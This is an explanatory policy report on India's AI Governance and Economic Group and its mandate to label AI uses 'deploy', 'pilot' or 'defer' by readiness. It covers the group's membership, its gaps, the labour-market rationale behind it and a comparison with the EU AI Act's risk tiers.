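# India's AIGEG and its mandate to sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"

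## How the AIGEG came about

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is a ten-member body of ministers, senior officials and government advisers that coordinates AI policy across India's central government. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created it on 13 April 2026 and gave it nine tasks. These include sorting uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on how ready the country is for them, and drawing up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment.

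A "use case" here means one application of AI to one task in one setting, such as reading X-rays in district hospitals. Sorting use cases by readiness is unusual. The European Union sorts them by how much harm they could do, and attaches legal duties to each level of risk. India has mostly not sorted them at all, and has let companies decide what to deploy under the supervision of their industry's regulator. Only five months before the AIGEG was created, a committee advising MeitY recommended keeping this approach. The three labels came from the Finance Ministry, where economists were worried about jobs.

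### Who makes AI policy in India

MeitY leads India's AI policy. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give it responsibility for both the adoption and the regulation of AI systems. To promote adoption, it runs the IndiaAI Mission, which by August 2025 was offering startups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models. It also administers the main law regulating digital platforms, the Information Technology Act of 2000. MeitY was still in the lead in December 2026, when Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the ministry was late with a paper its minister had promised on 8 October to deliver within a month.

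Many other bodies share responsibility for AI. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, works on the national AI strategy, and the Principal Scientific Adviser advises the government on science and technology. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, for banking, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India, for the stock market, write and enforce the rules in their own sectors. State governments also have a role because the constitution gives them the main responsibility for hospitals and agriculture and a shared one for education. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, describes responsibilities spread across many agencies, with room for better coordination.

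India had no general AI law in 2025 and no single regulator for new technologies, so agreeing on a common position on AI across government offices required a new body.

### A governance group and an economic council

MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to write an AI governance framework. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, led the committee, according to a press report that LexisNexis republished as *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). A broader group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, had worked on an earlier version, which went out for public comment that January. The finished AI Governance Guidelines are not binding. Sood presented them in New Delhi on 5 November 2025, as News On AIR reported in *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*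 (2025).

Most of the document concerns principles, existing law and voluntary measures by industry. Its chapter on institutions proposes the body that became, with changes, the AIGEG. Ravindran's committee wanted a small, permanent "AI Governance Group" to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, oversee national initiatives, promote useful deployment and study new risks and gaps in the law. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it, and India's recently established AI Safety Institute would provide technical assessments. Regulators would keep their enforcement powers. The committee listed the creation of the group and the TPEC among the short-term items in its action plan.

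That proposal did not address how fast India should adopt AI, or who might lose work as it did. Those questions came up in the Economic Survey, the Finance Ministry's annual report to Parliament on the economy. The ministry's Chief Economic Adviser oversees its writing. Governments use the Survey to air ideas as well as to report figures, and its proposals are not binding. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, tabled the 2025-26 edition on 29 January 2026, according to *Economic Survey 2025-26*, Bhanote's (2026) summary for the research institute PRS Legislative Research.

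The AI chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, proposes an "AI Economic Council". One of the council's most urgent jobs would be to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption" in a country with abundant labour. It would work with private firms on a ten-year deployment roadmap and keep the spread of AI in step with education and training. The chapter also suggests that the council might have the power to classify AI uses as "deploy now", "pilot" or "defer".

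A box in the chapter describes this council as "separate from the Governance Council", evidently meaning the group that MeitY's committee had proposed. Elsewhere, the chapter calls that group a strong foundation for light, risk-based regulation, but it gives the two bodies different work. MeitY's group would handle legal gaps, accountability and risk, while the council would assess whether the economy could absorb a given use of AI yet, considering "moral imperatives" as well as technological ones.

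Ravindran's committee had also developed its proposal further, listing functions, a chair, likely members and a supporting committee. The box on the economic council sets out five principles but names no chair, members or legal form. That difference probably made it easier to fold the council into the group than to set up both, though MeitY has not given this as a reason.

### One body instead of two

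In mid-February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed the governance group and the expert committee as recommendations. Two months later MeitY acted on them by Office Memorandum, an internal government order that ministries in India usually use to tell other offices about a decision. Parliament does not vote on it. The memorandum that created the AIGEG, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), is two pages long, is dated 13 April and signed by a deputy secretary, and records the minister's approval. The government announced the group on 16 April.

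The AIGEG's name and list of tasks reflect its two sources. Six of the nine tasks repeat, nearly word for word, what Ravindran's committee had written about its governance group. The other three come from the Survey: the roadmap, the classification of use cases, and advance assessment of AI's effects on jobs. The official statement, which Rediff quoted in *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, presented the AIGEG as giving "formal effect" to the recommendations of both documents. That is true of most of the functions but not of the structure, since the Survey had recommended two bodies and the government formed only one.

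MeitY adopted the economic council's assignments but left out most of the principles meant to guide them. The Survey called for every major AI deployment to show a credible path to net social and economic benefit. It also called for strict limits on the misuse of surveillance, the monitoring of workers and algorithmic discrimination, and for skills policy to rank equally with technology policy. None of this appears among the AIGEG's tasks.

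IndiaAI, the official portal for the government's AI programme, gives the reason for creating the AIGEG as keeping policy, implementation and oversight aligned while individual regulators retain their own domains. This is reasonable, because two high-level councils with a say over the same deployments would have needed a way to settle their disagreements, and companies would have had to deal with both. But a separate economic council could have told MeitY from outside that a use it was promoting ought to wait. Within the AIGEG, a member has to raise that objection in a group chaired by MeitY's own minister.

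### Who sits on it

The memorandum lists members by office. A "secretary", in Indian usage, is the top civil servant in a ministry or department.

| Office | Role in the AIGEG | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Electronics and IT | Chair | Heads MeitY |
| Minister of State for Electronics and IT | Vice-chair | Junior minister at MeitY |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Member | Advises the government on science and technology |
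| Chief Economic Adviser | Member | Oversees the writing of the Economic Survey |
| Chief executive of NITI Aayog | Member | Runs the government's policy think tank |
| Secretary, Department of Telecommunications | Member | Telecoms policy and licensing |
| Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs | Member | Finance Ministry department that prepares the budget |
| Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Member | Research funding and science policy |
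| Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat | Member | Staff of the council that advises on national security |
| Secretary, MeitY | Member and convener | Runs MeitY's civil service and convenes the group |

Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was also minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, chaired the group when it was created, and Jitin Prasada was vice-chair. In its *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the AIGEG India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

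The AIGEG differs from the group that Ravindran's committee proposed. The committee proposed the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but MeitY appointed its own minister. This gives the group more political weight, because a minister can take a decision to cabinet and defend it in Parliament, which an adviser cannot. MeitY also holds three of the ten seats, those of the chair, vice-chair and convener. The committee had suggested including the home and foreign ministries and several regulators, but none of them has a seat. The regulators it suggested were the telecoms and competition authorities, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator, and the bodies that oversee medical research and universities.

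They were replaced by the Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs, neither of which was on the committee's list. The economists' inclusion is the clearest sign of the Survey's influence on the AIGEG's membership. The Chief Economic Adviser, whose office came up with "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", now helps to apply those labels and is the member most likely to argue for waiting.

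The AIGEG's membership leaves out several ministries whose work bears on what the group has to judge. The memorandum's idea of readiness includes skills and the capacity for labour adjustment, which roughly means how well affected workers can keep their jobs, change them or find new ones. Yet neither the labour ministry nor the skills ministry is a member. The health, agriculture and education ministries are also missing, although the Guidelines list healthcare, farming and schooling among the sectors where AI could do most for the country. No state government has a seat, even though states run most of the public hospitals and schools where a "deploy" label would have to be put into practice. The AIGEG can consult all of these, and one of its tasks is to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, but consultation gives a ministry less say than having its secretary present when the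 group decides that a use of AI should go ahead.

### The expert committee

MeitY set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) on the same day as the AIGEG, through a companion order, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). The public broadcaster's News On AIR reported this on 18 April in *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). TPEC is a standing body that advises the AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation, policy abroad and India's AI diplomacy, but the AIGEG makes the decisions.

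It has six members, including MeitY's secretary, who chairs it. Two are academics: Ravindran, whose committee wrote the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry associations. Tech Observer, in *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026), lists the sectors these associations cover as software and services (NASSCOM), data protection and cybersecurity (the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM founded), and electronics and IT hardware manufacturing (MAIT).

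The civil servant who convenes the AIGEG also chairs TPEC, the committee that advises it, and half of TPEC's members represent companies that build or sell technology. They are reasonable people to ask about what AI systems can do or how a rule would work in practice. The Survey's questions are harder for them, because TPEC has no seat for a labour economist, a trade union or a specialist in training. Its terms of reference also do not mention jobs, the roadmap or the sorting of use cases. They follow what Ravindran's committee wrote in November 2025, before the Survey came out, and still call the body TPEC serves the "AI Governance Group". MeitY added the Survey's economic tasks to the AIGEG's mandate without adding anything to TPEC's terms of reference.

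## What the mandate says and leaves open

The three economic tasks come last on the AIGEG's list of nine. Each is one sentence long, and together they total fewer than ninety words. The first six tasks deal mainly with coordination, compliance and risk. A commentator for the IAPP called the mandate "rather broad".

### The three labels

MeitY told the group to sort uses of AI into "categories such as 'deploy', 'pilot' and 'defer'", according to how ready India is for each one. Readiness has four parts: "data availability, skills, legal frameworks and capacity for labour adjustment". MeitY defined neither the labels nor the four parts, so readers have to infer their meaning from ordinary usage and from the Economic Survey 2025-26, where the sentence originated.

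On a plain reading, "deploy" means that a use can spread at normal speed because the country already has what the use requires. "Pilot" means a trial, limited by place, time or number of users, to find out whether the use is ready to expand. "Defer" means that a use should wait because it has failed a test it could pass later, once the necessary data or law exists or the affected workers have other jobs to move into.

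"Defer" is therefore different from a ban. The Survey discusses bans in its section on safety, which lists predictive policing, facial recognition and inferring people's emotions among the uses where restrictions could be non-negotiable. More data or better training would not make those uses acceptable, so "defer", which means "wait", is a poor label for them.

### The four tests

**Data availability.** A tool that reads chest X-rays needs images from the kinds of patients and machines it will be used with. The Survey describes India's data as diverse and underused, with problems of fragmentation, quality and compatibility between systems. It recommends structured, anonymised, machine-readable datasets for priority sectors. MeitY's test covers only availability, and it is arguable whether a district hospital with ten years of X-rays on film meets it.

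**Skills.** The mandate does not specify whose skills it means. The Survey discusses the engineers who build and adapt models, and whose know-how passes mostly from person to person. It also discusses the foundations everyone needs, such as literacy, numeracy and reasoning. The people who would work with the tool every day need skills that fall between these two. India might have plenty of engineers able to build the X-ray system but too few hospital staff who know when to overrule it.

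The term **"legal frameworks"** could mean that the law allows a use, or that it settles who is responsible when the use goes wrong. India has a 2023 data protection act and sector-specific rules, but the wider legal position is unsettled. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected the AIGEG to push for a unified framework covering developers of language models and chatbots. The Survey had preferred oversight by existing sector regulators to "a single omnibus AI law". The AIGEG must also study gaps in the law and the need for amendments, so it can influence the legal readiness it is supposed to judge.

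**Capacity for labour adjustment.** This test concerns what happens to workers as a system spreads, while the others concern whether the system can work properly and lawfully. The Survey includes it because rapid deployment could displace workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, while delay could leave firms stuck at low productivity. The answer depends on the occupation, the place and the use. If an AI tool helps nurses with paperwork and no hospital cuts staff, little labour adjustment is needed.

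### How the wording changed

The classification task comes from "Sequencing over Speed", the third principle in the Survey's box on an AI Economic Council. MeitY kept it with a few changes.

| Point | Survey, Box XIV.5 | MeitY's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the job | The council "may be empowered" to classify | Classifying is a listed task |
| First label | "deploy now" | "deploy" |
| Range of labels | Three | "categories such as" the three |
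| Data test | "data" | "data availability" |
| Principle behind it | Phase adoption in line with institutions and skills | None given |

Sorting AI uses is now one of the AIGEG's listed tasks, whereas the council might never have received the authority to do it. But MeitY assigned only a task, not the power the economists had in mind, and the sentence assigning it does not require anyone else to follow the result.

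Dropping "now" from "deploy now" may be just a minor edit, but it changes the sense a little. "Deploy now", "pilot" and "defer" read as an order of deployment in which the deferred uses will eventually be deployed too, while "deploy" on its own reads more like a judgement on the use.

The words "such as" matter more because they leave the list open. The AIGEG could add "deploy with conditions" or "prohibit" without a new order. Some press coverage missed this, with Tech Observer reporting that the group would sort use cases into "three categories". The actual wording lets the group add a category for uses that are ready but dangerous, which have no obvious place among the three.

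### The roadmap and the jobs assessment

The AIGEG's second economic task is to develop, with "industry and other stakeholders", a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade. MeitY wants the roadmap to assess the job profiles affected, the geographical concentration of the effects, and the "extent of automation and augmentation". AI automates work when it takes over what a person did, and augments it when the person still does the work but gets more done, or does it better, with AI's help. The same product can do either. Software that marks suspicious patches for a radiologist to check augments the radiologist's work, but a hospital that sends out the software's report unread has automated it.

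The Survey had proposed nearly the same exercise in sharper terms. It called for an account of where "displacement" would be most concentrated. MeitY changed this to "impacts", which can include new jobs as well as lost ones, and dropped the Survey's purpose for the roadmap, which was to control the pace of adoption. But MeitY widened the consultation beyond private firms to other stakeholders, which leaves room for trade unions and state governments.

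The Survey also recommended transparency reports and product registration, so that the government could track how fast AI was spreading. The AIGEG's tasks include nothing similar. Without such a record, the group would have to plan ten years of deployment knowing only part of what companies had already deployed.

The remaining task is to assess the labour-market effects of AI adoption "in advance" and to prepare mitigation strategies and transition plans. MeitY specified that these plans must take account of informality and of differences in skill and between regions. Informal work, which has no formal contract or social protection, is very common in India. It makes the assessment harder because a company's payroll does not show the informal workers who depend on its business.

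The equivalent passage in the Survey lists a fourth item, "limited safety nets", which MeitY left out. Safety nets directly affect the capacity for labour adjustment, because workers without savings or unemployment benefit can't spend several months retraining and have to take whatever work is immediately available.

MeitY did not connect the three tasks into a single process in which the advance assessment would supply evidence for the labour test, the four tests together would produce a label, and the roadmap would set out when a deferred use might move up. The assessment concerns "AI adoption" in general, so a single national study could meet the requirement, and the mandate does not require an assessment before the group labels a particular use. Officials who spoke to Aryan in April described plans for consultations to identify the job profiles affected, which suggests that they meant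 to start from occupations rather than use cases. There is also dispute over how accurately anyone can forecast effects on jobs.

### The Survey's three stages

The idea of a "phased" roadmap comes from the closing section of the Survey's AI chapter; MeitY did not describe the roadmap that way. The section recommends that India build "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last", so that it does not commit too early to a technology or a set of rules.

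In the first stage, the government would get its newly announced institutions working and make experiments easier. It would host a shared code repository, pool access to public datasets and computing power, and introduce new data categories and audit requirements under the data protection act. It would also expand "earn-and-learn" schemes, in which students combine study with paid work.

The second stage would begin once those experiments had produced evidence. Certified computing infrastructure within India would expand, and the government would write AI firms' obligations into formal rules, graded by scale and sector. The AI Safety Institute would add structured testing to its analysis, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

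The Survey's long-term goals are secure access to advanced chips and the sustained adaptation of schools and the labour market. It gives no dates for any stage. Its details do not quite match the slogan, because most of the binding rules come in the middle stage and the last stage is mainly about resilience.

This sequence is for government policy and does not determine when any particular use should go ahead. A crop-disease app, for example, could be labelled "deploy" during the first stage. The sequence and the labels are hard to reconcile for uses that replace workers, because the labour test is based on capacity today, while the Survey treats labour-market adaptation as long-term work. If such uses must wait until that work is well advanced, many could remain on "defer" for most of the decade, but if they need not wait, the labour test will hold back very little. A roadmap with dates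 and stages could settle this, but MeitY did not ask for either.

### What the mandate leaves unspecified

Most basically, the mandate leaves open how large a "use case" is. One possible unit is the problem statement. EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) covers a list of these that the Cabinet Secretariat compiled from 62 ministries and departments. The report's examples of existing government AI are very specific. They include a system that listens for elephants along 141 kilometres of railway and Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot that directs citizens' complaints to the right office. But the officials who spoke to Aryan talked of concentrating funds on a limited number of use cases in health, farming and education, which sounds like a much larger unit.

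An AI use can be defined too broadly or too narrowly. "AI in hospitals" would put billing, X-rays and surgery under one label. Labelling each product separately in each district would be precise, but it would produce far more cases than ten senior officials could consider. The mandate also does not specify whether a label must apply to the whole country. MeitY wants transition plans to reflect regional differences, and data and skills surely vary between regions too, but these differences are not mentioned in the classification task.

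MeitY also did not decide who proposes a use case. It could be a ministry, a company, a regulator or the AIGEG itself, and the choice will affect the results. Companies have good reason to submit uses they expect to pass but little reason to submit any that might be marked "defer", particularly if they can carry on without asking. The expert committee could search for such cases, but MeitY gave it no role in finding or scoring them.

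The mandate sets no threshold for passing a test and assigns no weights to the four tests. It also does not require the AIGEG to publish its labels or its reasons. The Survey was stricter about disclosure in related areas, calling for public results from safety evaluations and public impact assessments for high-risk deployments. If the AIGEG does not publish its labels, hospitals cannot act on them and trade unions cannot challenge them.

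The mandate also sets no timetable for reviewing labels, although readiness can change when a law passes, a dataset opens or a training scheme fails. Pilots in particular need an end date and a measure of success, or they can run indefinitely. A company whose product is labelled "defer" has no stated route of appeal, nor do workers who think a "deploy" label was given without considering them.

The two-page order that creates the AIGEG does not include rules for scoring AI uses. Such orders normally do not, and the AIGEG is free to write its own. The choice of rules matters because it can decide whether a use is sorted into "deploy", "pilot" or "defer".

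### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an AI voice agent to take over its first-line customer-service calls, and the AIGEG scores each test from 0 (nothing in place) to 3 (fully ready). The scores, scale and thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Test | Invented score | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data availability | 3 | The company has years of recorded calls |
| Skills | 3 | Indian IT firms can build and run the system |
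| Legal frameworks | 2 | Data protection law applies, but liability for wrong answers is less clear |
| Capacity for labour adjustment | 0 | Many staff do the same work in the same few cities, with few similar jobs to move to |

A result of 2 or more means "deploy", 1 to under 2 means "pilot", and below 1 means "defer". The group still needs a rule for combining the four scores, and each of these three is reasonable:

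| Rule | Calculation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | (3 + 3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 | 2.0 | Deploy |
| Average with labour counted twice | (3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 | 1.6 | Pilot |
| Lowest score | Smallest of 3, 3, 2 and 0 | 0 | Defer |

The same facts produce all three labels under different rules, and the mandate does not say which rule applies. The simple average is also sensitive to a change in one score. If one member of the group thought the law deserved a 1, the average would fall to 1.75 and the label would change to "pilot".

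An average lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another. That is hard to defend here, because good call recordings do not help a clerk who has lost a job. Taking the lowest score makes every test a condition that the use must meet. This suits data, skills and law fairly well, since a serious gap in any of them can make a system unworkable or unlawful. For labour, it would hold back any use that displaced many people who had no other work to go to, however large the benefit to everyone else. The Survey's "Sequencing over Speed" principle is closer to the stricter rule, but MeitY's wording is compatible with any of these rules. It is also compatible with using no formula, and ten officials may well prefer to discuss each case.

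The definition of the use case can matter even more than the rule. Suppose the company applies only for night calls, which nobody answers now. No one would lose work, so the labour score might rise from 0 to 3. The simple average would then be 2.75, the average with labour counted twice would be 2.8 and the lowest score would be 2, so every rule would give "deploy". A company that wanted that label would have good reason to apply for night calls first and add daytime calls later, and the mandate provides for no review that would catch the change.

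## The case for sorting AI uses by readiness

The main advocate of sorting AI uses by readiness is V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the Economic Survey. He wants India to use AI, but he worries that companies left to themselves may replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs. His office therefore proposed a public body that would decide, one use at a time, what can spread now and what should wait.

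Pacing the use of AI is different from slowing its development, which some people outside India have called for. India is not at the frontier of AI development, and analysts told CNA that the country's more immediate concern was adopting AI widely and managing the consequences (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

### Why the pace matters

India must create an average of 7.85 million non-farm jobs a year until 2030 to employ its growing workforce, according to *Labour in the AI Era*, the AI chapter of the January 2025 Economic Survey. Many of its IT workers do low-value tasks that are easy to automate, and people who lose such jobs have little to fall back on. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Nageswaran argued that AI would help richer, ageing countries by making their workers more productive, but would cause difficulties for countries that are still growing,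 such as India (Semafor, *India warns over AI's threat to youth population*, 2026).

Companies have good reason to adopt AI quickly, because it makes capital more productive relative to labour, particularly in white-collar services. Nageswaran's office concluded in the Economic Survey 2025-26 that firms trying to cut costs would rapidly expand their use of AI and might come to see some jobs as redundant. When a company cuts a job, it keeps the saving in wages, while the former employee, the family and perhaps the state bear the cost of the months without work. Job losses can also slow India's growth, which depends heavily on consumption, because people without wages buy less.

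Nageswaran has also warned that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn a profession, as Free Press Journal reported in *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'*. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money at once, but the resulting shortage of experienced staff comes years later and affects other employers too.

A hypothetical example shows how much timing can matter. A company pays a clerk 100 a year and can buy an AI system that does the same work for 80. If the clerk moves straight into another job producing 100, the country gains 20 a year. If the clerk is out of work for a year, the company still gains 20 but the clerk loses 100, so the country is 80 worse off that year and needs four years of gains to make it up. Waiting a year avoids this loss if the clerk can then move straight into another job, but only postpones it if the clerk would still spend a year out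 of work.

Waiting is also expensive when the clerk could have found work at once, because the country gives up 20 for every year of delay. Nageswaran's office accepted this when it warned of firms stuck at low productivity. In October 2026, Tom Orlik, the chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth, as Business Standard reported in *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026). At that upper figure, postponing the entire gain by a year would leave output nearly 1% lower than it could have been, though deferring only a few uses would reduce it much less.

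Because haste and delay are both harmful, the Economic Survey 2025-26 defines the problem as "not whether to adopt AI, but how to pace its diffusion".

### Why a public body, and why use by use

One company can't solve this problem by adopting AI slowly. A bank that keeps its clerks while its rivals automate has higher costs and may lose business, so even managers who would prefer to move slowly have reason to keep up. Nageswaran's office at first relied on persuasion anyway. In the January 2025 Economic Survey, it asked companies to introduce AI "over a longer horizon" and warned that otherwise the state would have to tax the profits made by replacing workers, which would leave everyone worse off. Later that year Nageswaran cautioned business leaders against over-deploying AI at the expense of labour, according to Outlook Business' *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions*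 (2025). The proposal for a council to set the pace came the following January.

The reason for sorting individual uses, instead of slowing AI down in general, is that AI will affect some workers much more than others. The economist James Bessen studied American industries such as steel and textiles and found that new technology caused mass job losses only where demand was saturated. Where customers had large unmet needs, higher productivity increased employment. Nageswaran's office applied Bessen's method to India and suggested that AI could add jobs in finance and health, but that outsourced call centres might lose them.

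Goldman Sachs also expected uneven effects, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). In the bank's view, India might lose fewer jobs to AI than other countries because physical work is less exposed, but its service industries would feel more of the impact. If that is right, slowing AI adoption in every sector would hold back much of the economy to protect one part of it.

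The government could instead let AI spread freely and support the people it displaces. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists brakes as only one of four kinds of policy for dealing with AI's effects on workers, alongside "steers, buffers, and shifts". Nageswaran's office also wants support for workers. The January 2025 Economic Survey called for "enabling institutions", which teach people new skills, and "insuring institutions", which protect their living standards between jobs. But these institutions take a long time to build, and slowing some uses of AI could limit the harm in the meantime. This is probably the most persuasive version of the case for sorting, because it makes deferral temporary and gives the government work to do during the delay.

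Others have shared the worry about jobs. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that labour-saving automation could concentrate its gains among a few winners and hurt developing countries with abundant labour. Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, raised concerns about AI in a joint letter with Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho and Sharad Sharma of the iSPIRT Foundation. All of them wrote before the three labels existed, so their warnings support caution about jobs more than they support sorting AI uses in this way.

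NITI Aayog has argued for speed. Its *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), named after the government's goal of a developed India, says the country needs growth of 8% a year and has "no option but to significantly raise productivity". One of its two main proposals is to accelerate the adoption of AI across industries. Faster adoption is compatible with pacing when a use is ready, but the two conflict when a use raises productivity by replacing many workers at once. NITI Aayog's chief executive and Nageswaran both sit on the AIGEG.

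### The other four principles

Nageswaran's office wrote four other principles for its proposed council, besides the one behind the labels. They set out what the council should look for and what should happen while a use is on hold.

The "Human Primacy and Economic Purpose" rule requires every major deployment to show a net benefit, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy AI. The benefit can be in "employment, productivity diffusion, or public service quality", so a use that cut jobs could still qualify if it improved a public service enough. "Major" is not defined, and a strict reading would cover a great many companies.

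"Labour-Market Sensitivity by Design" is the source of the AIGEG's task of assessing effects on jobs in advance. Applied to a single deployment, it would require a company that wanted to automate its clerks' work to give some account of where the clerks would go.

"Co-evolution of Technology and Human Capital" addresses the problem in the clerk example that waiting helps only if new jobs become available. The government would have to reform education, adapt vocational training, offer reskilling and recognise new credentials while AI spread. The Economic Survey 2025-26 suggests that some of the jobs might be in nursing and elderly care, which are already short of staff, and expects India's dependency ratio (dependants per person of working age) to double within a decade. It also lists electricians, physiotherapists and early childhood educators. These are plausible sources of work, but they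 need long training and may be far from where the displaced workers live. Nageswaran's office therefore wanted a survey of where understaffed jobs are, and support for people who move to take them.

The fifth principle, "Public Interest Safeguards and Ethical Non-Negotiables", contains the limits on surveillance and discrimination that MeitY left out, and adds one on opaque decision-making by AI. These limits would apply however well prepared the country was, so the principle has little to do with the pace of AI adoption.

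In the same chapter, Nageswaran's office also raised a concern unrelated to employment. It welcomed AI in education as a supplement for teachers and students, but feared that students who let AI do their thinking and writing would not develop those skills. It wanted the council to prevent this too, though a label for "AI in schools" would cover both a tool that explains algebra and one that writes a student's essay.

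### Learning from early adopters

Waiting could also let India learn from other countries' expensive mistakes. Nageswaran's office described India as a relatively late mover with "the benefit of hindsight". It said early adopters had scaled up AI when capital was cheap and regulation weak, and were now committed to energy-intensive systems and large investments with no clear way to earn the money back. India could instead favour small, task-specific models that can run on phones or personal computers, and develop its rules alongside deployment. Nageswaran has since argued that India's limited exposure to the AI investment boom could become an advantage if enthusiasm fades, according to Free Press Journal's *India Could Benefit If Global AI Boom Falters*.

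This is a good argument against copying the American race to build data centres, but a weaker reason to defer particular uses, because an Indian bank can use AI even if India has built none of that infrastructure. Watching others also teaches only so much, since people learn to build models mainly by working on them, and the Economic Survey 2025-26 calls passive consumption "the riskiest position of all". People probably learn to supervise an AI system in an Indian hospital the same way, which favours small trials over waiting.

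India also has less time than Nageswaran's office once expected. The January 2025 Economic Survey assumed that cost, unreliability and missing infrastructure would slow the spread of AI and give India time to prepare. It judged the field "still far from" a model that could produce original, publishable research, which AI systems can now do. In February 2026 Nageswaran said the window was "still open, but it is not indefinite", according to Business Standard's *AI progress will not happen by 'drift', needs urgency* (2026). He added that every year of delay narrowed India's economic and technological options, according to IANS's *Can't afford delay in using AI for inclusive growth, says CEA Nageswaran* (2026). Faster progress in AI makes the choice of pace more important but leaves less time to build the institutions that would make waiting worthwhile.

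### Whether the government can set the pace

The argument so far gives good reason to think that companies may move too fast, but it does not show that a government group would choose a better pace or could make companies follow it. Nageswaran's office based its case for the council on India's needs and did not cite a government that had paced AI this way. Sorting AI uses well would require the state to coordinate across institutions, act under uncertainty and change course when its assumptions prove wrong. The same Economic Survey, in another chapter, calls for a state with more capacity to do all three.

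Nageswaran has stressed the limits of what government can do. In July 2026 he said, "Government can build the runway, but it cannot fly the plane" (Outlook Business, *AI is real threat to traditional GCCs, skilling key to India's edge*). In September he told companies that policy "cannot be the only instrument" and that they had to invest, hire and pay fairly (Business Today, *'Private sector must invest, must hire and compensate fairly'*, 2026). He was talking about skills and growth rather than the "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" labels, but the same companies decide how much work to automate.

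He has also sounded less alarmed than his office's proposal might suggest. In June 2026 he complained of "far too much fear and far too little information" about the threat from AI, The Tribune reported in *AI can be more disruptive*. He also noted that AI was raising productivity in fields such as radiology without fully replacing the professionals. A shortage of information is a better reason to run pilots than to tell a company to wait.

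The best reply is that the state can influence companies without commanding all of them. In its proposals on data, Nageswaran's office called access the state's most effective lever. Companies that met their obligations could receive government datasets, join national AI programmes and compete for public contracts. The AIGEG could use its labels in the same way, for example by persuading public hospitals to buy only systems for uses marked "deploy". That would give it real influence over public services, but much less over a private company that buys its AI from a foreign supplier and wants nothing from the government.

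### Foreign competition

Deferring a use in India does not stop anyone from adopting it elsewhere. Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian firm to process claims, and the AIGEG defers the use of AI for that work. The insurer can buy an AI system itself, or hire a firm in another country that has one. If it does, the Indian clerks lose their jobs anyway, and their employer loses a customer it might have kept by automating.

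Nageswaran's office largely conceded this point for the IT industry. It warned that foreign companies might no longer need Indian firms for the bulk of their work, and that the industry could lose its main attraction "if adaptation lags". For exporters, the greater danger is therefore moving too slowly. In July, Nageswaran was blunter about global capability centres, the offices foreign companies run in India to do their own work. He said centres that offered only simple tasks at low cost were "under real threat" and should move "from cost to capability". That is sensible advice for the centres, but the more demanding work may need fewer people, or different ones, so workers could lose their jobs even if the industry survives.

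Supporters of pacing can reply that much Indian work does not compete with foreign firms. Clerks in a government office serve people who cannot take their business abroad. An Indian bank's customers are also unlikely to switch to a foreign one because a person still answers the phone. In such cases deferral could protect jobs for a while but leave service slower or more expensive. Use-by-use sorting can treat domestic and export work differently, which a general slowdown cannot. But none of MeitY's four tests covers whether the work can move abroad. If displaced workers have few other jobs available, the labour test counts against deployment for both domestic and export work, even though deferral might lead to export workers being laid off sooner.

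## The case for sorting AI uses by risk

The main alternative to sorting AI uses by readiness is to sort them by how much harm they could do to people. The European Union does this in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act imposes heavy legal duties for software that ranks job applicants, because a bad ranking can keep someone out of a career, and almost none for spam filters. A use's risk tier does not depend on whether Europe has enough data, skilled staff or other jobs for the workers it displaces.

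### The tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, describes four levels of risk.

| Risk | Examples | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, inferring employees' emotions | Ban, with some exceptions |
| High | Scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Duties before and after the system goes on sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated video | Duty to disclose that AI is involved |
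| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No specific duties |

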